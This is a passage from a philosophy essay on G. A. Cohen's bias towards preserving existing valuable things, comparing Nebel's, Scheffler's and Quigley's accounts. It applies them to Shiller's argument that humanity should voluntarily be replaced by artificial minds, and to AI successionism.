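### Respecting a status

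Bader suggests giving up the bonus. Cohen complained that maximizers care about bearers of value only for the value they bear, and Bader argues that giving the bearers more value does not answer this complaint. He finds it more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect. Nebel similarly describes a kind of value that is not "a quantity to be promoted". Alternatively, or in addition, Bader thinks we might develop a view on which value cannot be separated from its bearer, so that the bearer is never just a container for value.

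On the status view, the sculptor who replaces x with y fails to respect x. Once y exists, we must respect it too, but this gives us no reason to approve of what happened to x. y's future status could not have been a reason to make it, any more than the respect we would owe a possible person is a reason to have a child. On this view, what we owe a thing because of its status also doesn't grow every year.

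The status view is harder to apply when we have to weigh valuable things against each other. Cohen allows replacement for a large enough gain, so respect for a statue must give way at some point, but the view does not specify that point. The formula at least gives a definite answer once we supply the numbers. A defender can point out that promises also give way to emergencies, and that nobody has a formula for that. But Cohen also wants the bias to guide us when we can save only some of the things we value, and it is not obvious how respect for each of them would help us choose.

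Suppose a flood threatens five fine statues, and we can save them only by breaking up a sixth and using its stone for a dam. With a bonus of 3 each, we would lose 13 and save 65, so the choice is easy. If a statue's status is like a person's, the choice is much harder, since most people think it wrong to kill one person to save five. Chappell doubts that Cohen opposed sacrifices for the sake of greater existing value, and breaking up the sixth statue does seem sensible. A statue's status would then have to be weaker than a person's, strong enough to rule out replacing the statue with a slightly better one but not to rule out using it to save five others.

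The status view is also incompatible with consequentialism, at least as Pettit defines it. Sass considers whether a consequentialist could accommodate the idea by counting respect itself as something valuable to promote. He doubts this is worthwhile, because it complicates a theory whose main attraction is its simplicity, and because we do not respect a heritage by producing as many historic objects as possible. Promoting respect can also conflict with showing it. If demolishing one war memorial would cause such outrage that people took better care of ten others, someone trying to maximize respect might have to demolish it.

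## Does the reason come from existence, from attachment or from the thing's own good?

If a statue has a status that we must respect, we still need to know why respecting it means keeping it. A host can respect a guest without wanting the guest to stay for ever. Nebel considers three explanations of why we should preserve a valuable thing even when something equal or better could replace it, and turns each into a principle:

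- *Existential conservatism*: we have reason to preserve any existing thing whose value is not merely instrumental. This is Cohen's thesis, as restated earlier.
- *Attitudinal conservatism*: we have reason to preserve a thing if it is worth valuing and we do value it. This is Samuel Scheffler's position.
- *Object-affecting conservatism*: if a thing is worth caring about for its own sake and would be better off for being kept, that benefit to the thing is a reason to keep it. This is Nebel's own proposal.

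(McPherson uses "existential conservatism" differently, for an appreciative attitude towards the given world.) All three principles can explain why a sculptor should hesitate to break up a much-loved statue to make a slightly better one. Their implications differ for things that nobody loves and things that gain nothing by lasting longer.

### Attachment and acquaintance

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, bases many of our reasons on our existing attachments and our disposition to preserve what we value. He distinguishes valuing a thing from believing it is valuable. Most of us believe many things are valuable without valuing them ourselves. Someone who values a thing is also open to emotions about it, such as distress if it comes to harm, and sees it as giving them reasons that similar things do not. If an antique rug has been in your family for generations and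 you value it, you have reasons to look after it that other people lack, and that you don't have for other antique rugs.

The bias towards existing things follows from what valuing involves. To value a thing is to be attached to it, attachment requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with something that doesn't exist yet. You cannot value a friendship you have not formed, or a painting nobody has painted, in the way you value those you already have. Even if you are certain you would come to love the replacement for your statue just as much, you don't love it yet. So you have a reason to keep the old statue that you cannot yet have for the new one.

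Cohen's argument didn't explain why we would be biased towards things that already exist. Jill the painter cared about paintings and not about quantities of beauty, yet she had no bias towards existing paintings. Scheffler can explain the bias while agreeing with Cohen that we should care about the thing and not just its value.

Why should an old attachment count for more than a new one that you know will be as strong? In a 2015 lecture, Scheffler answered that nobody could be as attached to future friends as to present ones, so it makes no sense to call us irrational for failing to be. A critic could tell us to give up attachments altogether, but that would be an objection to attachment itself, not to its favouring present things over future ones. Scheffler rejects that advice too in *One Life to Lead* (2025), because he thinks we lead good lives by engaging with the world as we find it.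 His 2015 answer shows that our feelings must favour existing things, but it is less clear that our decisions must, since I can take into account that I will love next year's house even though I cannot love it now.

### What is good for the thing

Nebel begins with a mistake he finds in G. E. Moore, who thought of goodness as a single property that different things can have, as they can have mass. If you replace a 3-gram object with another 3-gram object, you lose no mass. If value were like mass, you would also lose nothing by replacing a person or a statue with an equally valuable one.

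Nebel thinks there are several kinds of value, two of which matter here. A thing has *status-value* if it is worth caring about for its own sake. Kantians attribute this kind of value to people when they say that people have dignity and not a price. Status-value is not an amount, and it gives us no reason to produce more things that have it. The other kind is what is good *for* someone or something. Your good and mine are separate, so a benefit to you does not compensate me for my loss.

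If a thing has status-value, we have reason to want things to go well for it. Being preserved is often better for it than being destroyed, so we have reason to preserve it for its own sake. Replacing an old statue with a new one does not cancel this reason, because the old statue does not benefit from what is good for the new one.

Nebel denies that we have an equal reason to make the new statue for *its* sake. Many philosophers accept that it cannot be better for a person to come into existence than never to exist, because if she never exists, there is nobody for whom that is worse. Nebel applies the same reasoning to anything that can fare well or badly. The old statue would lose the rest of its existence, but an unmade statue loses nothing. This answers the maximizer, because although the beauty of an unmade statue may be a reason to make it, it is not a reason to make it for the statue's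 sake.

The principle seems to create a problem for the view. If existence is not better for a thing than never existing, it is puzzling how continuing to exist could be better for it than ceasing to exist. Nebel replies that we are comparing a longer life with a shorter one. A woman who dies at forty may have had a worse life than if she had lived to eighty, and we can say this without working out how well off she is when dead. He thinks a friendship can similarly be better off for continuing.

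A thing's own good gives people a reason to preserve it only if the thing also has status-value. Some policies would have been good for the Nazi Party, but the party was not worth caring about for its own sake, so its own good gave nobody a reason to preserve it.

### Where the principles disagree

Nebel tests the principles on the cases below. The entries show what each principle implies at first sight, and some are open to dispute.

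| Case | Existential | Attitudinal | Object-affecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sandcastle or pavement drawing | Reason to keep it indefinitely | Depends on how we value it | Reason to keep it for its proper span |
| A pleasant sensation that could be better | Reason to keep it | No reason to keep it | No reason to keep it |
| A forgery that stands in the way of a lost original | Reason to keep the forgery | Depends on whether we can be attached to a lost book | Possibly some reason on each side |
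| A college recently changed for the worse | Reason to keep it as it now is | Reason to restore it while the old attachment lasts | Possibly some reason on each side |
| An unseen planet | Reason to keep it | No reason to keep it | Reason to keep it, if it has status-value and a good of its own |

Sandcastles and pavement drawings were a problem for Cohen because his principle seemed to require us to keep them for as long as possible. Scheffler can say that people who love a chalk drawing love it partly as something that will wash away, so they may be sad when it rains but have no reason to shelter it. On Nebel's view, it may be bad for the drawing if someone scrubs it off before the artist meant it to fade, and good for it to last a long time, but not good for it to last for ever.

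To say this, Nebel needs some account of what is good for a drawing, which he suggests might depend on the artist's intentions or on whatever makes the drawing beautiful. Both suggestions are somewhat problematic. If it depends on the artist's intentions, the artist could make it good for the drawing to last for ever just by changing their mind. If it depends on what makes the drawing beautiful, then caring about the drawing's good is hard to tell apart from caring about its beauty, which was the maximizer's mistake.

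Cohen's principle implies that we have a reason to keep the pleasant sensation, but we don't seem to have one. Scheffler can say that we enjoy sensations without being attached to them. Or perhaps we are attached to a kind of pleasure and not to each instance of it. Nebel imagines people losing the capacity for sexual pleasure and gaining a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure. We might regret this even if they felt better overall, but we don't mind when one pleasant moment gives way to a better one. Nebel's own, simpler explanation is that pleasure has no status-value, because we should care about it for the sake of the person who feels it and not for its own sake. His principle therefore gives us no reason to preserve it.

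### Forgeries and restorations

The second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* is lost. Nebel imagines that we discover a fake written by Averroes, the medieval philosopher, and that we could recover the real book only by destroying the fake. If the fake has value of its own, Cohen's principle gives us a reason to keep it and no reason to recover Aristotle's, because Aristotle's no longer exists. Nebel thinks our loyalty should be to the original.

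Scheffler's principle doesn't protect the forgery as long as nobody has grown attached to it. But no living person has read the original either, so it is hard to see how anyone could be acquainted with it. Scheffler might say we are attached to our thoughts about the lost book. Nebel objects that we also have thoughts about books nobody has written yet. If valuing such a thought gives us a reason to make it come true, acquaintance no longer explains the difference between past and future, as it was supposed to.

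The college example raises the same question about something people did know. In that example, All Souls has become a Christian rock record label but could still change back. Cohen's principle favours the label, provided it has some value. Scheffler's favours the old college, since its members are still attached to it and have had no time to grow attached to the label. As the years pass, their attachment may shift, and the reason to restore the college would then fade. Nebel thinks this is right, because we should not have to stay loyal for ever to whatever we valued first. But it means that the more quickly the members adapt, the sooner they lose their reason to restore the college.

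Nebel thinks that resuming existence might be good for the old college, but that we may also have a reason not to destroy the label if it too is worth caring about for its own sake. He expects the reason to bring back the college to be stronger, because the college is more worth caring about. He says the same about Aristotle's book and the forgery.

Quigley objects that these cases don't test the right thing. If the original is better than its replacement, a maximizer would restore it too. We need a case in which the new institution is at least as good as the old one, and there Nebel's principle seems to offer no bias towards restoration. Both institutions would benefit from existing for longer. If anything, Quigley argues, we should favour the new one, because the old one has already suffered the harm of destruction and it isn't clear that a thing keeps its status after it has gone. (We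 do seem to owe respect to the dead, so perhaps it does.)

The objection depends on counting the old and new colleges as two things. If All Souls survived its transformation but is worse off, restoring it is more like curing an illness, and Nebel can say that we should do it for the college's own sake. But this reply works only if the change was bad for the college, so it fails if the college is flourishing as a record label.

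### Things that nobody values

The unseen planet is the hardest case for Scheffler because nobody is acquainted with it, so nobody values it in his sense. Nebel thinks we would still have reason to preserve it, even if destroying it would make way for a more beautiful planet. He says the same about great works of art that no one appreciates.

Not everyone shares this judgement. At the workshop Chappell described, one participant thought we would not mind if God replaced very distant things with better ones. Quigley points out that concern for remote planets and ecosystems is not an everyday intuition, and that most people happily eat factory-farmed pigs, whose status is surely more secure than a planet's. Even if we should preserve remote beautiful things, it is not obvious that we have more reason to preserve them than to create them, and unless we do, there is no conservative bias. Cohen's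 and Nebel's principles can both explain the judgement about the planet, but this is an advantage only if the judgement is right.

Scheffler also has to explain more familiar cases. Nebel doesn't value opera or Slavic literature, but he thinks it would be wrong to let them perish if he could easily prevent it. Quigley is convinced by the obvious explanation that other people value them and would suffer from their loss. But Nebel also considers a case in which the loss is slightly better for the people concerned. Suppose you would lose 10 units of well-being if your opera house closed, and would later gain 11 from a concert hall that could open only in its place. You gain overall, so I can't object that the exchange harms you. Nebel thinks I should still prevent it if I easily can, because I have the same reason as you to preserve what you value. Quigley doesn't answer this case. He might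 say that I should respect your attachment as well as your well-being, but then my reason would no longer be simply to prevent harm.

### Can a statue have a good of its own?

Nebel's principle works well for people because we already believe that they are worth caring about for their own sakes and that things can go well or badly for them. Both beliefs are controversial when applied to statues.

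According to Stang's *Artworks are Not Valuable for Their Own Sake*, the experience of understanding a good artwork is valuable for its own sake, but being good art does not make the work itself valuable in that way. A pill that produced the sensations of a Mahler symphony would not be good art, because we would not be experiencing *the pill*. The work is therefore part of the valuable experience and not merely its cause. But a part of something valuable for its own sake need not be valuable for its own sake. Stang's example is a dramatic rest in a Beethoven sonata. The sonata could not exist without the rest, but nobody values the rest for its own sake. If this is right, a statue's artistic merit gives it no status-value, though the statue could have status-value for another reason.

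In *Artworks are Valuable for Their Own Sake*, Gentry replies that we should not separate a work from the experience it makes possible. Gentry compares artworks to living things. A builder gives the logs in a cabin their purpose, but the wood in a living tree grows as it does because it belongs to the tree. An artwork is likewise a whole with its own purpose, and we have to understand it on its own terms. This somewhat supports the idea that statues have status-value, but it does not show that anything is good *for* a statue. The parts of a sonnet may all serve the whole, but it doesn't follow that the sonnet fares better if people keep printing it.

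Nebel relies partly on examples. Chipping a sculpture seems bad for it, and grinding it up seems worse. Dumping radioactive waste is bad for an ecosystem, and bulldozing it is worse. These claims sound natural, but so does the claim that rust is bad for a car, and we can say that without meaning that anyone should care about the car for its own sake. We may mean only that a rusty car is a worse car, or less useful to its driver.

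Philosophers disagree about which things have a good of their own. According to Bruckner, the default view is that only beings with feelings do, while a rival view includes anything organized towards an end. Bruckner argues that a thing has a good of its own if it produces and maintains itself in a way that adapts to its surroundings, as a plant does but a statue does not. Wayne Sumner challenges even the claim that organisms without feelings have a good of their own, as Dussault discusses in *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*. Nebel reports that Sumner was willing to say that a mountain can be more or less perfect, but doubted that we have any reason to care, because a mountain has no point of view.

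Bruckner also says that rocks uncontroversially have no good of their own. The unseen planet may therefore have none either, since it might be little more than a very large rock. Nebel mentions Judith Jarvis Thomson's broader view, on which things can be good even for inanimate objects that nobody made, but on that view human wants determine what is good for such objects. People have no wants about a planet they have never heard of. If they did hear of it and wanted a more beautiful planet in its place, it is hard to see why preservation would still be good for it.

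Friendship is also a difficult case for Nebel, who says that breaking a promise to a friend is bad for the friendship and that ending the friendship is worse. Suppose two friends have grown apart, and both would be slightly better off if they parted and made new friends. They may have reason to stay friends out of loyalty, or because they still love each other. It is much harder to believe that they should stay friends for the sake of the friendship, as if it were a third party with interests of its own.

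Nebel does not insist that statues and friendships have a good. If only people and other sentient beings do, his principle would still protect people, but it would no longer explain most of the examples Cohen used to argue for his thesis. Nebel says we could then add Scheffler's principle to cover the rest, or conclude that our bias towards things like statues is unjustified. He also allows that his own principle may be false.

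### Attachment and contentment

Quigley thinks Scheffler was right to look to attachment, but changes the account in several ways. He replaces acquaintance with familiarity, which comes in degrees and can outlast the thing. You are no longer acquainted with your childhood home after someone demolishes it, but you remain familiar with it. People who lose such a thing usually grieve and go through a period of transition before they are ready for a replacement. This explains why they want to restore what they have just lost, and why that wish usually fades.

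We can even become familiar with things that have never existed. Quigley imagines someone who has spent years designing a dream home. It seems better to build that home for them than to give them a very different house of slightly greater value, even if they would eventually like the other house slightly more. Nebel thought it would be a problem for Scheffler if attachment could favour imagined things, but Quigley accepts this result. On his account, most attachments are to existing things because we live with them, so the bias towards existing things is a common pattern rather than a principle.

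Attachment also extends to things of no particular value, such as Cohen's eraser, and to bad things. Quigley finds it odd that Cohen's conservatism covers only what is valuable, since people who cling to an unjust law are obviously being conservative. He would call their conservatism indefensible. But even when justice requires us to end an arrangement, the harm to people attached to it still matters. Some of them may have done nothing wrong, like people who moved to a suburb when it was still a just arrangement, before it became bad for the climate.

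Quigley suggests treating the bias as a multiplier to explain how people can be too conservative. A moderate conservative might count familiar things at 1.2 times their value. They would then count a familiar café worth 10 as 12, and so prefer it to a new one worth 11 but not to one worth 13. Someone who multiplied by 3 would be too conservative.

This does not explain why we should have the bias. Quigley justifies it by the contentment that comes from accepting some of what we have. But multiplying still involves comparing, and accepting a thing as given seems to mean not comparing it with alternatives. Quigley replies that we usually deliberate only about close calls, so a bias keeps many questions from coming up. Or the bias may be a matter of how much has to go wrong before we start deliberating.

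O'Brien's Mirrored Histories case may show that this account is missing something. As Quigley describes it, in one history a valuable thing has always existed and is destroyed at a certain moment. In the other, it begins to exist at that moment and lasts for ever. Someone choosing between the histories would live alongside the thing for their whole life either way, so if the second history seems better, attachment does not explain why. Nebel's principle does not obviously explain it either, since the thing exists for an unlimited time in both histories, though Quigley leaves open that it might.

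Quigley is willing to grant the judgement, but thinks it is too abstract to explain the conservatism that Cohen found in every sane person. He is not sure that seeing no moral difference between the two histories would be a reason to question someone's sanity. This is a fair point about most people's conservatism. But Cohen also thought the bias was right, and a judgement can be evidence for a principle even if few people have considered it.

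Quigley keeps part of Cohen's distinction. People attached to a college care about that college and not about an amount of value, and a slightly better one would not immediately console them for its loss. But Quigley drops the line between particular and personal valuing, because on this account every reason of this kind depends on somebody's attachment. A donor with no tie to the college has only an indirect reason to preserve it, and the traveller who finds a chapel in an empty valley has no reason to preserve it, at least until growing fond of it. The college's value still matters, but mainly because it makes the members' attachment easier to justify.

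The dispute with the maximizer disappears too. Quigley says that broken attachments are bad and that the disposition to form attachments is good, so a maximizer can include both in the total. Cohen thought this left something out. Suppose the members' college will be replaced by a slightly better one, and a harmless drug could transfer their attachment to the new college overnight without making them any less inclined to be content with what they have. Nobody would grieve, so on Quigley's account there would be little left to regret. Cohen would still have regretted the loss of the old college.

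## Does particular valuing give a reason to keep humanity?

Cohen applies his distinction to human beings in a few sentences about genetic engineering. He supposes that genetic manipulation could eliminate envy, and says he would not want us to lose all our bad features, partly because they belong to the "package" that makes human beings the particular valuable creatures we cherish. He gives two reasons to preserve human beings as they are: they "exhibit a certain form of value", and "they are us" (2011 text, p. 209, quoted in Pugh and colleagues).

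The argument that "they are us" relies on personal valuing and gives a reason only to us. The appeal to a form of value relies on particular valuing. If it succeeds, even a visitor from another planet, with no tie to humanity, has a reason to want human beings to continue to exist.

Cohen doesn't say which form of value he means. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* considers two possibilities. The first is that human nature is itself intrinsically valuable, but then Cohen would have to explain what is good about traits that blind evolution happened to give us. The second is that human beings are valuable because they are rational and self-conscious, and the conservative cares about the particular creatures who have these capacities, including their accidental traits. The second seems the better reading. Pugh and colleagues point out that the accidents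 of evolution are not a problem for Cohen, because if we had evolved differently, there would have been a reason to keep that other nature.

Cohen was discussing changes to human beings, but his reason seems to apply at least as well to replacing them.

### The case for replacement

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that we should eventually let artificial creatures take our place. The argument runs as follows:

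1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, so that they can fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our faults, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. When we can make life much better for those who come after us without giving up much ourselves, we ought to, even if different beings will exist as a result.
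4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives if we spent them on artificial creatures.
5. So once we can make such creatures, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote our resources to them.

Shiller assumes the first two premises and devotes most of his defence to the third, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Most people think it would be wrong to keep warming the planet for our own gain, even though the people who suffer as a result would not have existed under a different policy. Shiller argues that if we have a reason not to make the future worse, we also have a reason to make it better. When our choices determine who will exist, we cannot raise or lower the well-being of any particular future person, only choose between a better-off group and a worse-off one. A rule against choosing the worse-off group is therefore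 also a rule in favour of choosing the better-off one. He adds that most large policies do some good and some harm in the far future, so we could hardly adopt any of them if only the harm counted.

Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing for us to do as a species. He rules out force and suicide, and has in mind a generation that has artificial progeny instead of children, or a population that dwindles over several generations. He leaves open whether anyone is obliged to take part, and allows that people may have a right to natural children.

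### The step Cohen would reject

Cohen need not object to the third premise for ignoring the identity of future beings, because the bias doesn't protect things that never existed. If a couple waits a year before conceiving, and so has a healthier child than they would have had, they haven't replaced anybody, since the other child never existed.

The disagreement begins with Shiller's assumption that choosing to have no people come next is the same sort of choice as choosing which people come next. Apart from the harm to people now alive, he treats a human future and an artificial future as two ways of using the planet to produce good lives, and recommends the more productive one. On this view, the end of humanity matters only for its effect on well-being or on some other value that humans contribute.

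Shiller answers objections in the same way. Some people think our imperfections give our lives depth, but he replies that we could give artificial creatures imperfections too, in whatever amount is best for them. We could try to improve human beings instead, but he thinks that starting from scratch will probably be easier, and that even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space. Others value humanity for adding to the world's diversity, and he replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are.

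Shiller admits that a critic could still hold that our value "cannot easily be replaced". He finds it hard to see what we have, other than naturalness, that our successors would have to lack, and he thinks it ad hoc to treat naturalness as a chief virtue. But Cohen's conservative can have a reason to keep humanity even if we have no kind of value that our successors would lack. Similarly, the conservative has a reason to keep a fine statue because it is a particular thing that has beauty, even if a better statue would have every kind of beauty it has. Shiller's replies show at most that artificial creatures could have every value that we have.

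Recent writing about AI successors often makes the same assumption. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that ideas in favour of letting AI succeed humanity have gradually gained momentum, and that some of their supporters explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. A reader's comment on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a LessWrong post, is an unusually clear example of valuing things for their value. The reader would happily see an imagined splendid forest replace many lesser forests, but not all of them, because variety has value.

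Opponents of replacement sometimes accept these terms. *Eigenism* (2026) holds that individuals, human or artificial, carry the most moral weight for a community when they bring it something irreplaceable. To guard against replacement, it invokes the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member adds to what a group achieves. This might protect people whose contribution nobody else could make. But if artificial creatures could contribute as much as we do, or more, as Shiller's premises imply, it is unclear what protection remains. Cohen's conservative would keep a valuable thing even if a substitute could contribute just as much.

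*Why I am not a successionist* rejects these terms but also gives up Cohen's first reason. Its author agrees that a definition of value that requires biological humans would be hard to justify, and opposes AI succession out of a preference for their own kind. Cohen's distinction leaves room for another position. We can accept that artificial creatures would be at least as valuable as humans and still think there is a reason, independent of kinship, to keep the valuable creatures who already exist.

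### A test without killing

People who recoil from the idea of replacing humanity are often thinking of people being killed. Killing people to make room for better ones is already wrong because it violates their rights, so we can learn little about Cohen's bias from this reaction. A case in which nobody's rights are at stake is a better test.

Suppose that everyone in some future generation freely decides not to have children. They make and bring up artificial creatures instead, and live comfortably with them for the rest of their lives. The creatures are conscious, look after the libraries and cathedrals, and have slightly better lives than human descendants would have had. The last human being dies in old age without regret. If there was a reason against this, we need to know which existing thing it was a reason to keep.

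The living people cannot be the particular thing that gives us a reason to keep humanity, because the decision does not shorten anyone's life. Cherishing them as particular people seems to favour extending their lives, and Pugh and colleagues observe that Cohen's view appears to support this over bringing new generations into existence. But this counts against human children as much as against artificial ones, so it gives the last generation no reason to prefer human children.

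It can't be their descendants either. Cohen included future things, but on Bader's reading the bias covers only those that will exist whichever option we choose. This generation's great-grandchildren would exist under only one option, so the bias doesn't protect them, just as it doesn't protect an unmade statue. The same is true of the artificial creatures before the decision. If the test case also included a distant colony whose inhabitants were certain to go on having children, their descendants would exist whatever everyone else decided, so everyone else would have a reason not to ruin things for them.

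We might say instead that the thing to keep is human nature. Pugh and colleagues doubt that this helps. They say that particular people actually exist, "not some abstract notion of 'humanity'". They think the argument applies only to changes we make to ourselves, unless we can make sense of humanity as an existing entity. Another problem arises if human nature is just a set of traits that many people share, because someone who cared about those traits, and not about who had them, would be making Diotima's mistake about beauty.

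Particular valuing can therefore count against the choice only if humanity is itself a particular thing. It would have to be something that people belong to, as fellows belong to a college, and ends when the last of them dies.

### Humanity as one long-lived thing

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two answers to why we should ensure that humanity survives: that we have reason to maximize the number of happy lives ever lived, and that sustaining humanity is the appropriate response to its final value. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites Cohen and Frick together for the view that humanity is an appropriate object of conservative valuing.

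The two answers differ over whether it matters how lives are spread through time. If only the number of happy lives matters, it would be no worse for many trillions of people to live all at once and then die out than for the same number to live over a much longer period. Frick thinks we have a reason to make humanity last, but that this doesn't give us a reason to make it more numerous. He says that cherishing and protecting a thing doesn't commit us to wanting more instances of it. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns illustrates this with the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can want to preserve without wanting more sphinxes.

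But Finneron-Burns thinks that Frick's point causes trouble for him. There is only one humanity, so when he says that we need not want more instances, he must be talking about individual humans. If we can respect the value of humans without creating more of them, we can respect it while letting humanity die out. (Frick has told Finneron-Burns that he does not intend this conclusion.)

Finneron-Burns also suggests that humanity is more like a forest than like the Sphinx, which gives Frick a reply. Someone who wants a forest to last needs new trees to replace those that die, but need not enlarge the forest or plant others. Frick can likewise say that we have a reason to create new people because humanity cannot last without them, but that this is not a reason to have as many people as possible.

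The forest example also helps with the doubt about whether humanity exists as a thing at all. A forest exists although its trees come and go, and All Souls still exists although all its fellows have been replaced many times. Since a college was Cohen's main example of a valuable particular, he could hardly deny that humanity is one merely because its members change. A more serious worry is that a college has rules and a common purpose, while for most of history people on different continents did not know of each other. Frick seems to think that some connection is needed. He imagines a series of human generations, each starting from scratch with no knowledge of earlier ones, and says that much of what we mean by humanity would be lost even though the species survived. Humanity is certainly a looser thing than a college, but the trees in a forest have no common purpose either, and we can still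 tell when a forest has gone.

Anyone who is still doubtful could consider smaller things, such as a language or a tradition of choral singing. These already exist, and each is worth keeping. If they could not continue without human beings, particular valuing would give us many smaller reasons, instead of one large one, to keep humanity.

### Would artificial successors continue it?

Frick's argument is about extinction, and it does not follow that we have the same reason to keep humanity when successors are ready to take over. According to Frick, humanity is special partly because of its capacities for complex language, rational thought, art and science, and its sensitivity to moral reasons. Shiller's artificial creatures would have all of these. As Nebel's example of the two dresses suggests, Frick's claim that humanity has final value does not by itself show that we should refuse an equally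 valuable substitute. To object to replacement, Frick also needs something like Cohen's bias.

The successors might also be humanity themselves, rather than a substitute for it. Finneron-Burns notes that Nick Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and that Toby Ord would extend the word to new kinds of moral agents if we gave rise to them. On such definitions, the last generation would be continuing humanity with new members, and a conservative would have no more reason to object than when a college elects new fellows.

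Finneron-Burns rejects these definitions and uses several cases to show what humanity requires. In one, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. In another, everyone lives a wretched life. The species survives in both, but Finneron-Burns holds that humanity does not, because humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. It follows that humanity would also end if machines replaced us, even if they could do everything we can.

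Finneron-Burns accepts that this definition needs a defence, because if we value reason, culture and flourishing, it is unclear why human bodies should matter. Finneron-Burns appeals to Bernard Williams, who thought that something can matter from our point of view without mattering from the point of view of the universe. On this view, it matters to us that our own kind reasons, has a culture and flourishes. This may be a good answer, but it is a form of Cohen's other reason, and it would not persuade the visitor from another planet.

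Cohen's distinction suggests an answer that the visitor could accept. You can care about a thing because of only some of its features. You may love a friend for her courage, but the person you love also has a bad knee and a loud laugh, and you don't want to exchange her for someone equally brave. Similarly, reason and art may make humanity worth cherishing, but what we cherish is a population of living creatures with a certain ancestry and certain bodies. Pugh and colleagues mention a view of this kind, on which being made of flesh has no intrinsic value but has particular value as a feature of the valuable beings we happen to be. If this is right, nobody has to show that human bodies are special.

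The answer shows only that flesh could be part of what we should keep. You could replace your friend's coat without replacing her. Someone who thinks the particular thing worth keeping is human civilization may say that our bodies are more like the coat, since the artificial creatures will have learned our languages and will think of themselves as our heirs. The professors in Cohen's example disagreed in much the same way about whether doctoral students would change what the college was.

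In the test case, it seems more natural to say humanity has ended. No artificial creature descends from a human being in the ordinary way, and the whole population changes within one lifetime. If all the trees in a forest died and engineers filled the site with machines that did everything trees do, we would say the forest was gone, even if the machines were better at it. (The answer is less obvious if the change is slow.) So the last generation brings a valuable thing to an end, and if Cohen is right about statues and colleges, it has some reason not to.

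### What the three conservatisms imply

That conclusion relied on Cohen's own principle. The three principles Nebel distinguishes give the same result for individual people in the test case, but they give a reason to keep humanity under different conditions.

| What might be lost | Existential conservatism | Attitudinal conservatism | Object-affecting conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people | No objection, since nobody dies sooner | No objection | No objection |
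| Possible human descendants | No reason to create them | No reason, since nobody can be attached to them yet | No reason to create them for their own sakes |
| Humanity as a continuing thing | Reason to keep it, if it is valuable for more than its usefulness | Reason to keep it, for those who value it | Reason to keep it, if it is worth caring about for its own sake and lasting longer is good for it |

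Existential conservatism most directly supports keeping humanity, and it gives the visitor a reason to do so too. But it supports keeping only what already exists. Suppose the artificial creatures have stored human embryos and later consider bringing humanity back to replace themselves. By then humanity is gone and the creatures are the existing thing of value, so the principle supports keeping them instead.

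According to attitudinal conservatism, whether the last generation has a reason to keep humanity depends on whether they value it. The people in the test case part with humanity so calmly that they may not value it, in which case they have no reason of this kind to keep it. This is awkward if we suspect that their calm is a mistake. They may also have grown attached to the first artificial creatures before deciding to have no children, and then attachment would also give them reasons to favour the creatures.

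Object-affecting conservatism weakens one attraction of Shiller's proposal. If it cannot be better for someone to exist than never to exist, the excellent lives of artificial creatures give us no reason to create them *for their sakes*, and the last generation would not be letting them down by having human children instead. This doesn't refute Shiller, who says we should prefer a better-off future generation and leaves open why.

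This principle supports keeping humanity only if humanity has a good of its own, distinct from the good of individual people. Finneron-Burns thinks that the two can conflict. People might have to give up a great many comforts to limit climate change, which would make humanity last longer but leave them worse off. If lasting longer is good for humanity, and humanity is worth caring about for its own sake, we could have a reason to impose hardship on people to benefit something that cannot feel anything. Frick avoids the worst of this problem by saying that we have reason to keep humanity flourishing, not to ensure that it "grimly soldiers on".

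It is also unclear whether lasting as long as possible would be good for humanity. Nebel allows that a conversation or a musical performance can reach its proper end, after which prolonging it does it no good. Someone might think that bringing up good successors and dying in peace would be a fitting end for humanity. It is hard to see how to settle this, because humanity has nothing like the composer and form that let us tell when a song is over.

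### How much of humanity, and at what price?

Shiller suggests that if preserving our species is valuable, we could keep a token number of people in small communities and use most of our resources for artificial creatures. He offers this as a reply to people who value diversity, but it also challenges anyone who follows Frick. If we have a reason to preserve humanity as one continuing thing, but no reason to make it larger, a few small communities might be enough.

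There must be some limit to how small humanity can become and still be humanity. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population, and thinks that humanity would be over although the species had not yet died out. Reducing humanity to ten million people with universities and orchestras would no doubt change it, as reducing a college from fifty fellows to ten would change the college, but it need not become something else. Particular valuing therefore seems to count against the extinction that Shiller recommends, but perhaps not against handing most of the planet to artificial creatures.

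Shiller also objects that keeping people for the sake of diversity may be unfair, because it means creating beings who are worse off for that purpose. A similar objection applies here. Cohen complained that maximizers treat valuable things as vessels for value, and if we have children in order to keep humanity going, we may seem to treat them as vessels too. But our reason for having a child does not determine how we must regard the child afterwards. A couple may want an heir for the family farm and still love their daughter for herself. If her life is good, she seems to have no complaint about not being a happier artificial creature, since that creature would not have been her.

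The size of the gain is a greater difficulty for Cohen. In the test case, the successors' lives are only slightly better than ours, so a modest bias could outweigh the difference. But Shiller expects lives that are close to the best possible and produced more efficiently, with benefits continuing through every later generation. Cohen accepted that a large enough gain can justify replacement, and this gain would be about as large as anyone could describe. A conservative of Cohen's kind could therefore agree with Shiller about replacing humanity and disagree only about whether there was anything to lament. Shiller says the last humans need not feel anguish, but on Cohen's view they would still have lost something worth grieving for, however comfortable they were.

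The reason to replace humanity with something better may be weaker than the size of the gain suggests. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* points out that we do not harm a being by not bringing it into existence. It argues that partiality towards humanity could therefore justify refusing to replace humans with superior beings, even if partiality is too weak to override the claims of existing beings. Similarly, a reason to keep humanity based on particular valuing has to compete with the appeal of a better future, but it does not have to override anyone's claim to go on living. How much weight it has depends partly on how strong our reasons are to make the future better, which Cohen's distinction doesn't settle.

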